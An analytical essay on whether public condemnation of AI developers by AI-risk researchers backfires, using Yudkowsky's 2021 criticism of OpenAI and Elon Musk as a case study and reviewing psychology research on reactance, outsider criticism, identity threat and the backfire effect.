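# Does public criticism by AI-risk researchers harden the developers they criticise?

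## The dispute over Musk and OpenAI, and what backfiring means

AI-risk researchers study or campaign about severe harm from artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Some work independently and others work for developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. A researcher who thinks a developer is behaving dangerously can raise the matter privately or publicly condemn the developer or its leader by name. The target may change course, ignore the criticism, or become more attached to the practice the critic wanted to stop. Researchers disagree about how likely this last outcome is, and its likelihood affects whether they should speak out.

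One argument about whether such criticism backfires began in 2021 with a tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and the community blog LessWrong in 2009, where he has written hundreds of articles on the dangers of AI (Time, 2023). In a Twitter exchange about how much social status billionaires deserve, he wrote that the "OpenAI" launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that nobody involved in the launch had done anything else of comparable importance, and that the net impact of their lives was their share in that harm, "plus a rounding error".

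OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. The billionaire was Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, who helped to found OpenAI and put in $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The tweet dates from 2021, judging by its replies. One commenter counted six years since OpenAI's founding, and another suggested a hiring boycott of its staff starting in January 2022.

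### What the commenters feared

LessWrong readers discussed the tweet. The person who opened the discussion was unsure what to make of OpenAI, doubted that a remark in a Twitter thread was the best way to raise the subject, and asked whether people should debate it in public at all. Yudkowsky had written that the launch damaged a "nascent spirit of cooperation", and some readers did not know what he meant.

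A sympathetic commenter gave reasons for the charge. The commenter argued that because of OpenAI there were two world-leading laboratories instead of one, which made coordination harder, and that other companies had learned how to build large language models from OpenAI's publications. OpenAI's early ethos had also spread the idea that researchers ought to release everything, which makes it harder for a laboratory to go slowly when the stakes are high. The commenter conceded that much of this might have happened later anyway. An essay from the same community, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, makes the related accusation that worried people gave money to parties they trusted to solve the problem, and that the money made it worse.

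One reader wrote that, judging by Musk's public persona, there was a fair chance that calling him out would backfire and make him "dig his heels in". Yudkowsky would then have contributed to OpenAI's success himself, as he blamed others for doing. Someone replied that Musk had left OpenAI in 2018, partly because of a conflict of interest with Tesla. The first reader had known this but forgotten it, and thought the framing of the discussion had made an old dispute seem current. They fell back on the weaker claim that the point might still hold for some of the people then working at OpenAI.

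Others objected to the discussion itself. One commenter voted against having it in public forums, arguing that it would not affect what OpenAI did but could create the conditions for a culture war. Another, who also opposed public debate, described how it looks from inside the company. Many of OpenAI's staff came from the same community as their critics, this commenter wrote, and would find it hard to hear that friends were plotting against them, especially if they thought those friends were misinformed. They would be tempted to fight back or cut off contact. Employees who already had doubts might leave, while those who stayed would be more committed and less willing to listen. This commenter preferred one-to-one meetings, and several people wanted somebody to approach Musk privately.

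A reader who had once held the opposite view argued for talking openly. This reader used to act as if a "benevolent conspiracy" of sensible people somewhere had worked out which conversations were safe to have, but no longer believed in it. The reader also argued that people at different organisations needed public places to reason together, because they had no working private forum that kept a record, as a comment thread does. The reader accepted that a culture war was possible and harmful, and proposed to guard against it by trying unusually hard not to use arguments as weapons.

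Another reader disputed the premise that public debate changes nothing, arguing that many people who care about AI safety read LessWrong and might change their own relationship to OpenAI depending on what they found there. These people are third parties, meaning audiences other than the target, such as its staff, recruits, customers, investors, competitors and legislators. The same tweet prompted a post on a neighbouring forum aimed at third parties. Its writer asked why readers were not alarmed and listed things that alarmed people might do, from ending donations to OpenAI to organising Microsoft employees against funding it.

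A person who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years also sided with openness. These conversations had made the employee "deeply uncomfortable and anxious countless times", and newer colleagues had suffered from them too. The employee still thought them worth having, because people judging plans and forecasts need to ask what might increase the risk to humanity, including things OpenAI does. The employee was less hopeful about a debate over "what tech executives think about other tech executives". The distinction is useful, but Yudkowsky does both in his tweet, where he makes a claim about OpenAI's effect on the world and also judges the lives of the people who launched it.

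### Hardening and the outcomes that resemble it

The phrase "dig his heels in" is too vague to check. Hardening means that the target becomes more committed to the criticised position or practice than it would have been without the criticism. More broadly, criticism backfires when it serves the critic's aim less well than silence would have. Hardening is one way this can happen, but a condemnation could also alienate a sympathetic legislator or draw a competitor's attention to a technology it had not noticed, even if the target's own attitude does not change.

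Criticism can also harden its target and still leave the critic better off. A developer might resent a critic and pursue its plans harder, while recruits turn down its offers and legislators write a law that binds it. So the commenter who worried about Musk's reaction and the one who pointed to LessWrong's other readers could both have been right.

Several other outcomes are easy to mistake for hardening.

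| Outcome | What happens | Why it is not hardening |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The target carries on as it would have done anyway | Its commitment has not changed, even if it argues back |
| Retaliation | The target acts against the critic, for example by cutting off contact or funding | Its own position may stay where it was, or even soften |
| Concealment | The target keeps up the practice and discloses less about it | Outsiders know less, but the practice may be no more entrenched |
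| Cosmetic compliance | The target supplies in form what critics wanted, with little change in substance | It gives ground on paper and stays put in practice |
| A refusal already decided on | The target had made up its mind earlier and now announces it | The announcement is new and the decision is old |

Retaliation is the kind of backfiring that critics notice first, because it happens to them. It can accompany hardening, since a developer that has just punished someone for a complaint may find it awkward to accept the complaint afterwards. But when a developer stops inviting a critic to its events, that alone doesn't show whether its safety practices have changed.

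Concealment and cosmetic compliance raise a different problem, because outsiders can no longer reliably infer what a developer is doing from what they can see. If a company publishes a safety report after being publicly criticised, it may have run new tests or just described an old process in a new document. If it publishes less, it may have dropped the tests or just learned that critics will use its disclosures against it. Publishing less is a loss for a critic who wanted openness, even if the company is no more attached to the criticised practice than before, so concealment can amount to a backfire without any hardening.

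The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the company had already decided to refuse before it was criticised. From outside, this looks the same as hardening, because in both cases the company refuses after the criticism. Only the history of the decision distinguishes the two, and companies seldom publish it.

An organisation can also harden through a change in who works there. If the doubters resign after a public attack and the believers stay, the company becomes more committed even though nobody has changed their mind. The comment about employees leaving described this effect. A survey of opinion inside a criticised company could miss it, because the remaining employees could all hold the same views as before.

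### Belief, stated position and conduct

"Commitment" covers at least three things that can move separately: what the target privately believes, what it says, and what it does.

In the spring of 2023, Musk's public statements suggested that he was moving towards the AI-risk researchers, while his company registration suggested the reverse. In March he joined hundreds of others in signing an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. On 9 March a new business called X.AI Corp was incorporated in Nevada with Musk as its director, according to a state filing described by the NZ Herald. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that in June he said he had never thought anyone would agree to the pause, and had only wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one.

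Neither record shows what Musk believed, because his signature and his new company fit two accounts equally well. He may have sincerely wanted a pause, judged it hopeless, and decided that if others were going to build the technology, he had better build it too. Or he may have wanted competitors to stop while he caught up.

So anyone who claims that criticism hardened a developer has to say which of these things changed. Conduct matters most to a critic who fears a catastrophe. Anecdotes about backfiring rely heavily on statements, probably because statements are easier to collect and are often the only thing that changes within days of a criticism. However, an angry reply is weak evidence of what a company will do a year later.

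### The counterfactual test

The definition of hardening contains a comparison with something that never happened. To apply it one has to ask what the target would have done if nobody had spoken. Written out, the effect of a criticism is

effect = commitment after the criticism − commitment at the same date without it

and hardening is a positive effect. Observers can see only the first of the two quantities. The usual shortcut is to put the target's commitment before the criticism in place of the missing one, which goes wrong whenever the target was already on the move. Developers are nearly always on the move, and critics tend to speak up just when one of them has started going in a direction they dislike.

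Four kinds of evidence help to fill the gap, and all of them have weaknesses.

Timing is the easiest to check. It can rule out criticism as the cause of a change that came before it, but it can't show that criticism caused a later change, which may have many other causes. The longer the delay, the more of these there are.

Internal documents are better evidence, since people write them before they know what they will later need to argue. Emails showing a decision made months earlier would establish a prior refusal, and a message such as "after what they wrote about us, we are certainly not doing it now" would nearly prove hardening. Outsiders almost never see such documents unless a court orders their release. The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI did bring out a large set of emails and texts, and PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* identifies fear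 of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as a theme running throughout them. Press statements would not have revealed how much of the founders' thinking revolved around one competitor.

A criticised developer's own account of its motives is useful but not fully reliable. A developer who has hardened out of irritation will rarely admit it, and one who had decided long before may blame the critics because it is convenient. The reason a party gives also depends on whom it is arguing with. When Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in early 2018, the company linked the move to Tesla's own AI work, according to the NZ Herald. In a later statement about his lawsuit, OpenAI said that he had left when he failed to get majority equity and full control. Both explanations may be true.

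Comparing a criticised developer with developers nobody named comes closest to measuring the effect of criticism. Suppose a company publishes safety reports for eight of its ten models in the year before a critic attacks it, and for four of ten in the year after. That looks like hardening, or at least concealment. If its unnamed competitors also fell from eight to four, the cause is more likely something that affected the whole industry, and the estimated effect of the criticism is zero. If they stayed at eight, the criticism may explain the drop. Even then, critics do not choose their targets at random, so the named company may already have been on course to publish fewer reports. The attack may also frighten or annoy the unnamed companies, in which case the comparison will understate its effect.

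People with inside knowledge could often settle the matter, but they mostly keep quiet. A researcher who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 gave some reasons in a reply to the post that asked why readers were not alarmed. The researcher wrote that former staff with a poor opinion of OpenAI feel constrained about speaking in public, and that those who work for a competitor have a conflict of interest. Insiders' silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

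### Musk as a test case

The tweet condemned the launch of OpenAI six years earlier, which nobody could undo, so it is not obvious what digging in would have meant. Musk could have become more loyal to OpenAI, or more attached to the reasoning behind the launch, which was that the answer to a dangerous AI company is to start another one. The LessWrong commenter meant loyalty, but the two readings give different answers about whether the tweet backfired.

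Musk had almost no loyalty to OpenAI left to harden. Early in 2018 he had asked to run it, either by having Tesla absorb it or by owning most of a profit-making arm. His co-founders refused, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). After the tweet he moved further away. On 17 February 2023 he attacked OpenAI on Twitter for going closed-source and chasing profit, according to Futurism. He sued it in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had brought his claims too late, and the judge dismissed them. Musk said that he would appeal, and International Business Times reported that he was still trading insults with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that summer.

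This was not a success for Yudkowsky, though, because he objected to Musk's launching OpenAI, while Musk complained that it had stopped being what he launched. Some of those who agreed with Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's openness was one of the worst things about it. Musk's stated position on the merits of the launch has hardly changed. He still defended the original idea in court in 2026, testifying that he had wanted a nonprofit, open-source alternative to Google because he thought its co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously (Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google* summarises the testimony). He had given much the same explanation on Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported.

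The dates do not help connect the lawsuit to the tweet either. The tweet dates from 2021, and the jury found that Musk knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as that year, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Musk maintained that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. If the jury was right, the restructuring itself gave him a motive at the time. On Musk's account, two years passed before he was angry enough to act, and ChatGPT had become a success in the meantime. OpenAI's lawyers offered a third explanation, that he was trying to sabotage a competitor, and none of the three depends on the tweet.

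The other reading of digging in is harder to reconcile with the view that the criticism did no harm, because Musk went on to repeat what Yudkowsky had condemned. In 2015 he had helped to start an AI laboratory because he distrusted Google. In 2023 he started another, xAI, having come to distrust OpenAI as well. "I think there should be a significant third horse in the race," he said that May, naming the other two as OpenAI with Microsoft and Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2023). By July he was describing xAI as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to a later Fortune report (2023). If the 2021 tweet was meant to discourage billionaires from founding AI companies to save the world from other AI companies, it did not stop Musk from founding xAI.

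A second public exchange came much closer to the founding of X.AI than the tweet did. In late February 2023, Musk wrote on Twitter that he was having some existential angst about AI. Yudkowsky replied that many of the things Musk could do to relieve it would be "actively counterproductive", and warned him against the fallacy of "needing to do something". X.AI was founded within two weeks, so on timing alone this exchange is the best candidate for hardening in the whole story.

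The hardening explanation does not hold up well. *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company* (Prakash, 2023) relayed reports, already circulating by 28 February, that Musk was working on a competitor to OpenAI, and a project that has reached the newspapers is usually more than a few days old. Those reports gave a different motive, his dislike of what he regarded as ChatGPT's "woke" politics. His conduct in 2015 also counts against hardening. He had responded to a laboratory he distrusted by building his own long before Yudkowsky rebuked him for it, so the obvious guess is that he would have done the same in 2023 if Yudkowsky had kept silent.

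Musk's statements in those weeks suggest that he softened, if anything, rather than hardened. He called AI "quite dangerous technology", asked for a regulator, and said he feared he "may have done some things to accelerate it", which is close to the tweet's charge in milder words. He had stopped following Yudkowsky's Twitter account a few days before the exchange about angst, but that was minor retaliation, if it was retaliation at all. The two were talking again in March, so Musk was still paying attention to him. Musk nevertheless went on to found xAI, and his conduct again did not match his stated position.

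The backfire story fits Musk better if the warnings persuaded him than if they hurt his pride. In a 2021 interview Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, passed on a suggestion by the scientist Michael Nielsen that one of the largest effects of worry about AI risk may have been the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not endorse this, but he thought the people who spread the worry had not considered it enough. Musk's account of OpenAI's origins matches the suggestion closely, since he says he acted because a friend did not take AI safety seriously. On this view, he believed the technology was dangerous and concluded that he should own some of it, so politer criticism would have had the same effect, or perhaps a larger one.

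On the available evidence, the tweet most likely had no effect on Musk. Nothing on record shows that he read it. The trial documents might have contained a trace of its influence, but the lawyers were looking for evidence about a charity and its money and had little reason to look for his opinion of Yudkowsky, so the lack of any trace in the coverage proves little. The tweet was also one of several criticisms of OpenAI from the same circle, and nobody could separate its effect from theirs even with Musk's full correspondence. This conclusion is specific to Musk, who had left the company three years earlier and had plenty of quarrels of his own.

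The worried commenter's fallback claim was about a different group, the employees who were still at OpenAI and had something to defend. The discussion includes testimony from only one of them, who found such conversations painful and wanted them to continue, which is the opposite of digging in. But this employee was still reading LessWrong and willing to reply there. Colleagues who had hardened against the critics would presumably have stopped doing both, so the discussion would not include them.

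## Why public criticism might make a person dig in

The LessWrong reader who worried that Musk would dig in was going by his public persona. Psychologists offer more general reasons why people may resist criticism: they feel pushed, they have already taken a side in public, the critic is an outsider, or the criticism threatens how they see themselves. The evidence is uneven, and much of it measures irritation with the critic, which may not make people more committed to the practice being criticised.

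### Reactance

In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel someone is trying to take away a freedom get an urge to reassert it. He called this urge reactance. One sign of reactance is that the threatened option becomes more attractive. Brehm and his colleagues had students rate several records and promised they could choose one to keep at the next session. At that session the experimenters announced that one record, the student's third favourite, had not arrived. Students who had expected a free choice tended to rate the missing record higher than before.

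Later researchers applied the idea to messages. In 1976 James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders put up signs against graffiti in university toilets, some stern and some polite, and the stern ones attracted more graffiti. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen (2005) had students read health messages about flossing and binge drinking, and found that forceful wording made readers angrier and prompted them to argue back in their heads. Stephen Rains pooled 20 studies in 2013 and found the same combination of anger and arguing back.

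Reactance is well supported, but most studies of persuasion compare a bossy message with a mild one. They show that critics persuade less when they order people about. A bossy message might still persuade more than silence, so researchers would have to compare those two to show hardening.

Reactance also requires a threat to a freedom the person still has. A demand that a developer stop training a model threatens such a freedom, but Yudkowsky's 2021 tweet hardly did, because it was about a launch long past.

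An AI safety researcher describes something like reactance in the forum essay *AI scares and changing public beliefs*. The writer found it easy to convince laypeople that AI might be catastrophic, but very hard to convince machine learning experts. Out of frustration, the writer became more forceful with the experts and tended to talk as if they were idiots, with "predictably terrible results". The writer tried listening and arguing gently instead with a friend who had worked at DeepMind. They found that they mainly disagreed about timing, since the friend thought dangerous AI was about 30 years away, if it ever came. This conversation went better, but the essay does not report that the friend changed his mind.

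### Positions already taken in public

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard ran the classic experiment on commitment in 1955. About a hundred students judged the lengths of lines after hearing other people all give the same wrong answers. Some students had first written their own judgement on a sheet they signed and expected to hand in. They went along with the group far less often than students who had written nothing. Students who had written their judgement on a pad and then wiped it clean fell in between.

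The students who held out were right about the lines, so their stubbornness helped them. And the experiment shows only that commitment makes people less likely to change their minds. A chief executive who has told investors for years that rapid development is safe may therefore dismiss a critic without becoming any keener on rapid development.

Charles Kiesler and his colleagues came closer to testing hardening in a field experiment published in 1971. They asked women in New Haven to sign a petition in favour of giving high-school pupils information about birth control, and some then received a leaflet attacking the idea. When a campaigner later asked for volunteers, the women who had both signed and received the leaflet were the most willing to help. Other signers received no leaflet, so the experiment compares criticism with silence, which most reactance studies don't do. But it is one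 experiment, from a period when psychologists often drew large conclusions from small samples.

Public commitment can also help a critic. A developer that has publicly promised caution will look inconsistent if it abandons the promise, and critics can quote it. It is unclear how firmly such statements bind anyone. Elon Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI systems, then announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

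### Criticism from outsiders

People accept criticism of their group more readily from a fellow member than from an outsider. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) named this the intergroup sensitivity effect in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*. They had Australians read flattering or critical remarks about Australia by a speaker described as either Australian or foreign. Readers tolerated the Australian's criticisms surprisingly well but reacted defensively to the foreigner's. The researchers found the same pattern when the group was university students. In a further experiment, they traced the difference to readers seeing an insider's criticism as more legitimate and more constructive.

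Expertise does not seem to help an outside critic much. A University of Queensland news release (2004) reported Hornsey's finding that Australians were just as defensive towards foreigners who had lived and worked in the country for years as towards those who had never visited. This matters for AI-risk researchers because their opponents often dismiss them as lacking expertise. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to the field, lists the complaint that many leading safety researchers do not write code and so cannot judge the risk. If Hornsey is right, learning to code would do less to make developers listen to them than the complaint implies.

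The effect has held up in more rigorous studies than the original ones. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, pointed out that most early studies had too few participants and relied on questionnaire answers that had no consequences for participants. They registered their predictions in advance, recruited a large sample, and found the effect in both answers and behaviour. In a conference summary, Thürmer and McCrea report that two such registered studies, with 1,459 and 828 participants, confirmed the effect. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) extends the finding to African American, European American and Latino American students.

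However, people can resent a critic and still be willing to change. In a follow-up with 827 students from the same three groups, participants again judged outsiders' criticism more harshly, but their willingness to do something about the problem did not depend on who had raised it.

Some people go further and retaliate. In *Beyond motivated reasoning*, Thürmer and McCrea (2018) found hostile reactions to outside critics across five studies. In a later summary, they report that participants gave up more money to punish an outsider than an insider who had said the same thing. The entry on the paper in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful replication, Thürmer and McCrea's own 2021 study, and none by independent researchers.

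In the 2021 experiment, bystanders who belonged to neither group objected to outsiders' criticism even more strongly than the people being criticised did. Wounded pride cannot explain this, because the criticism was not aimed at the bystanders' own group. Thürmer and McCrea concluded that people follow a general norm against criticising someone else's group. If so, an AI-risk researcher who attacks a developer could put off a journalist or legislator with no loyalty to the company.

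It is not obvious who counts as an outsider in AI. A LessWrong writer might be an insider to an OpenAI engineer from the same community and an outsider to the engineer's manager. Whether the criticism is public also matters. Elder, Sutton and Douglas (2005), in *Keeping it to ourselves*, found that the intergroup sensitivity effect, in which people accept criticism of their group more readily from insiders than from outsiders, appears in private and disappears when the critic is clearly addressing a large public audience. In their second experiment, people judged an insider less favourably for criticising the group in front of outsiders, which may partly explain this. Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005), in *Keeping it in-house*, also found that people thought it less appropriate for insiders to do this. Colleagues may therefore tolerate an employee's complaint less if it is posted on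 Twitter than if it is raised in a meeting.

### Threats to identity

Another explanation for defensiveness is that people want to think well of groups they identify with, and work to restore their good opinion when someone threatens it. In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre tested whether people would put restoring that opinion ahead of other things they had to do.

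In the first experiment, 118 students at the University of Wyoming read a comment saying that Wyoming students lacked culture and diversity. Half believed a fellow student had written it, and half believed it came from a student at a rival university in Colorado. They had five minutes to divide as they liked between writing a reply and solving anagrams. Those who thought the critic was from Colorado spent longer on the reply and solved fewer anagrams, an average of 3.7 compared with 5.2. Two further experiments made the alternative to replying more attractive.

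| Participants | Competing task | Seconds spent replying to an insider / outsider | Replies that attacked an insider / outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 students in Wyoming | Anagrams | 90 / 129 | 3% / 21% |
| 153 students in Konstanz, Germany | A funny cartoon | 116 / 138 | 29% / 59% |
| 123 students in Wyoming | Anagrams, with tickets for a $30 prize draw | 115 / 123 | 13% / 26% |

The students in the first experiment spent more time on the outsider and insulted the outsider more often, but they disagreed with the comment no more than when a fellow student had made it, so their response was closer to retaliation than to hardening. In Konstanz, however, where the comment called Europeans arrogant and old-fashioned, participants also agreed less with an American critic than with a European one.

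In two more experiments, Thürmer and colleagues first let participants affirm their group's good qualities in some unrelated respect. The source of the criticism then no longer made a difference. This is the best evidence that the replies served to protect the group's image, since the effect disappeared once people had protected that image in another way. It doesn't fit easily with the bystanders' indignation in the 2021 work, and both motives may be at work.

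Whether a critic attacks someone's competence or their morality also matters. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don’t tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, begin with the former chief executive of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, who became very defensive when a journalist questioned the €26 million he received as his bank was taken over. They suggest that the journalist would have done better to question his competence as a banker. In the first of their two studies, 196 working adults recalled occasions when someone at work had criticised either their competence or their morality. Across both studies, people who remembered criticism of their competence thought better of the critic, felt more motivated to improve, and more often said that they had changed. These differences did not depend on whether the critic was an insider.

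If this finding holds, it is bad news for AI-risk researchers, who mostly make moral accusations. But the participants were recalling real quarrels, and accusations of dishonesty probably differ from accusations of incompetence in many other ways, including how often they are true and how easily the person can put things right, since training can fix a lack of skill but there is no similar remedy for dishonesty.

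*Who says we are bad people?* (Rabinovich and Morton, 2010) reports nearly the opposite. In its experiments, outsiders changed people's behaviour more when they blamed the group's character than when they blamed its circumstances. This happened only when other outsiders could see how the group responded, and the researchers attributed it to concern about the group's image. Yudkowsky's tweet fits those conditions well. On this evidence, public blame can improve people's behaviour, perhaps because they care how they look, and a developer with the same motive could respond by only appearing to comply.

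It is also easy to attribute an opponent's views to identity threat. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records six speakers who say that researchers and institutions avoid the subject because it is unsettling. It also records the opposite accusation, that people campaign to suppress AI because they feel smarter machines threaten their status and identity. Neither accusation is credible without evidence about the particular person.

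### The backfire effect

People who warn that criticism will make things worse often cite the backfire effect, the finding that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported it in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In 2005 they gave 130 students a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq and hinted that the country had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some students' copies also included a correction, which described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons just before the invasion. About a third of the conservatives who read no correction agreed, compared with nearly two-thirds of those who read it.

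The original paper's results were more mixed than its reputation suggests. In a second study, with 197 students in 2006, the correction about weapons no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole, but a correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue did. A correction about stem-cell policy did not backfire among liberals.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for the effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 participants. They chose 52 issues on which partisans were likely to resist the facts, and no correction backfired. An earlier draft had reported one exception, the question about Iraqi weapons, but it disappeared when they simplified the wording. Nyhan and Reifler joined them in 2020 for further experiments, in which they corrected misstatements by Donald Trump. His supporters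 accepted the corrections and thought no worse of him. In 2021 Nyhan wrote that the backfire effect could not explain why political misperceptions last.

Correcting a factual error seldom makes people believe it more strongly, but this does not settle whether condemnation hardens a developer. Nyhan and Reifler's students read a statement about Iraq that neither pressured nor blamed them. Wood and Porter did not test reactance, which is a response to pressure, or identity threat, which is a response to blame. The later research suggests that the factual claim in Yudkowsky's tweet was unlikely to backfire, but it leaves open what effect his verdict on the people involved might have. The Trump experiments give critics another reason for caution, because they show that people can accept the facts and still keep their loyalties.

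The backfire effect's history should also lower confidence in old, striking results from small samples, such as the New Haven petition. Hornsey's effect was first found in small samples too, but it reappeared when researchers tested it properly.

The essay on AI scares takes a similar view of climate politics. Its writer notes that about half the American public became more sceptical of human-caused climate change as experts came to agree on it, but doubts that the backfire effect was responsible and instead blames the rewards people get for sharing their friends' beliefs. If so, public criticism could slowly harden a developer's staff by making opposition to AI-risk researchers part of fitting in there, even if no single criticism makes anyone dig in.

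### AI researchers and the warnings about superintelligence

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people and the danger that they might escape human control. Celebrities, including Musk, repeated the warning. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) describes the response in 2015 and 2016 as a backlash from researchers who thought attention should go to existing technology. Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* that the alarm distracted people from discrimination by systems already in use. Oren Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in print that it could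 deserve attention.

The reaction extended beyond researchers. The president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, dismissed the concern as Luddite paranoia and warned that it could cost the field money. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that investment in AI had reached record levels during the debate. The fear of losing funding persisted anyway. *AI Risk Skepticism* lists it, along with fear of regulation, among the reasons people give for keeping quiet about the risk.

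The warnings probably didn't cause these opinions. Baum traces them to the failure of early AI researchers' predictions of human-level machines, after which most of the field turned to narrower problems and came to regard talk of the distant future as bad for its respectability. Ng and Etzioni may have said in 2015 and 2016 what they would have said in 2010 if anyone had asked. The warnings certainly gave them a reason to speak, but nobody measured whether the warnings also made them more hostile.

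One paper from the worried side had a friendlier reception. In 2016 Dario Amodei, who now leads the developer Anthropic, and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed technical problems and presented them as accidents that near-term systems might cause. According to Baum, Amodei said that people from both camps praised it. The paper accused nobody and gave engineers something to work on, so we can't tell from its reception which of these mattered.

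A year before his account of the two camps, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute divided the ways of influencing AI researchers into two types in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017). Extrinsic measures work on researchers from outside, whether or not they want to build beneficial AI, through constraints such as a rule that forbids a design, or incentives such as a payment for choosing a better one. Intrinsic measures aim to make researchers want to build beneficial AI. Examples include cultivating a norm in the community, having someone researchers respect deliver the argument, framing it in a way that appeals to them, and attaching a stigma to harmful work.

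Baum's main claim is that people react to extrinsic measures, and that their reactions can decide whether the measures work. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their pets succeed with little enforcement because most owners comply. A measure can also leave things worse than no measure would. Baum's example is a constitutional ban on burning the American flag, which some people think would lead to more flag-burning as a protest against censorship. Baum doesn't use the term, but this would be reactance. The example is a guess, since no such ban exists, and Baum applies the argument to AI by analogy, without data on AI researchers. Softer measures can meet resistance too. American environmentalists proposed pollution taxes partly because they expected industry to prefer them to outright limits, but industry has largely avoided the taxes as well.

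Public condemnation fits both of Baum's types, extrinsic and intrinsic. It is an extrinsic incentive because it is a social penalty, but it can also start a norm by teaching onlookers that a practice is shameful. Baum lists stigma among the intrinsic measures, so his framework does not amount to advice to be polite.

The forum post *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* takes stigma much further. It calls on the public to denounce AI developers' employees as traitors to the species, leave them to months of shame and ostracism, and then offer them redemption if they blow the whistle on their employers. Another participant replied that this works only once most people already agree. They argued that disapproval deters meat-eaters in parts of India where most people are vegetarian, but elsewhere would mostly make the vegetarians look strange. On this view, the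 effect of condemning developers' employees depends on how many of their colleagues and neighbours share the condemnation.

### From students to a chief executive

To get from these experiments to the prediction that public criticism hardens a developer, one has to accept five premises:

1. The head of the company notices the criticism and feels it as pressure, blame or an outsider's attack.
2. People who feel this way become more attached to the practice under criticism, and do not merely dislike the critic.
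3. Chief executives react roughly as the participants in the experiments did.
4. The reaction lasts until the company makes a relevant decision.
5. The chief executive's attitude determines what the company does.

Leaders differ in whether they notice public criticism. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued with AI-risk researchers in public for years, while Musk may never have seen the 2021 tweet.

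The evidence is weakest for the claim that disliking a critic makes people cling to the criticised practice. Participants in Wyoming insulted the outsider but disagreed with the comment no more than usual. Rabinovich and Morton's participants responded to outsiders' blame by behaving better. The main evidence for the claim comes from Kiesler's petition-signers, who had signed up to a cause before anyone attacked it. A founder who has publicly made building advanced AI their mission is more like these signers than like a student whose university someone has called uncultured.

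Most of the participants were students, and they had little at stake. When Thürmer and colleagues offered tickets for a $30 prize draw, the extra time that participants spent answering an outsider shrank until it was no longer statistically detectable. A chief executive has far more than $30 to lose by acting on resentment. But founders also identify with their companies more than most students do with their university, and in the same experiment the outsider's comment hurt performance most among the students who identified strongly with theirs. The experiments don't show whether the stakes would restrain founders more than their identification with the company would provoke them when billions of dollars and their life's work are involved.

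Most laboratory studies also measure reactions within minutes of the criticism. A developer may make decisions about training a model or publishing a safety report months later, after consulting lawyers and engineers. Anger could fade in that time, or it could turn into a public commitment if the chief executive answers the critic in an interview and then has a statement to defend. That risk would give critics some reason not to force an immediate reply.

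Even a chief executive who has hardened may not get his way. A board can overrule or dismiss him, investors can threaten to withhold money, and engineers who are hard to replace can threaten to leave. Co-founders can refuse him, as Musk's did in 2018. Any of these people may not take the same criticism personally, though staff who identify with the company may rally to its leader. Studies of how companies and governments respond to public pressure bear more directly on a developer's conduct than experiments on individuals do. The psychology applies best to a founder who holds most of the votes and has surrounded himself with people who agree with him, because nobody else in the company is then in a position to concede to the critics.

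## Arguments for restraint: candour and enmity

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, thinks that hostile critics have already made Yann LeCun, a prominent scientist, harder to reason with. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, posted on LessWrong on 24 May 2023, he partly blamed AI safety advocates for the way LeCun had come to talk about the dangers of AI. He also argued that the whole industry was learning from attacks on OpenAI to disclose less. The first effect would require LeCun to have taken the hostility personally, but the second would not require resentment, since even a calm executive might stop publishing things that critics use against the company.

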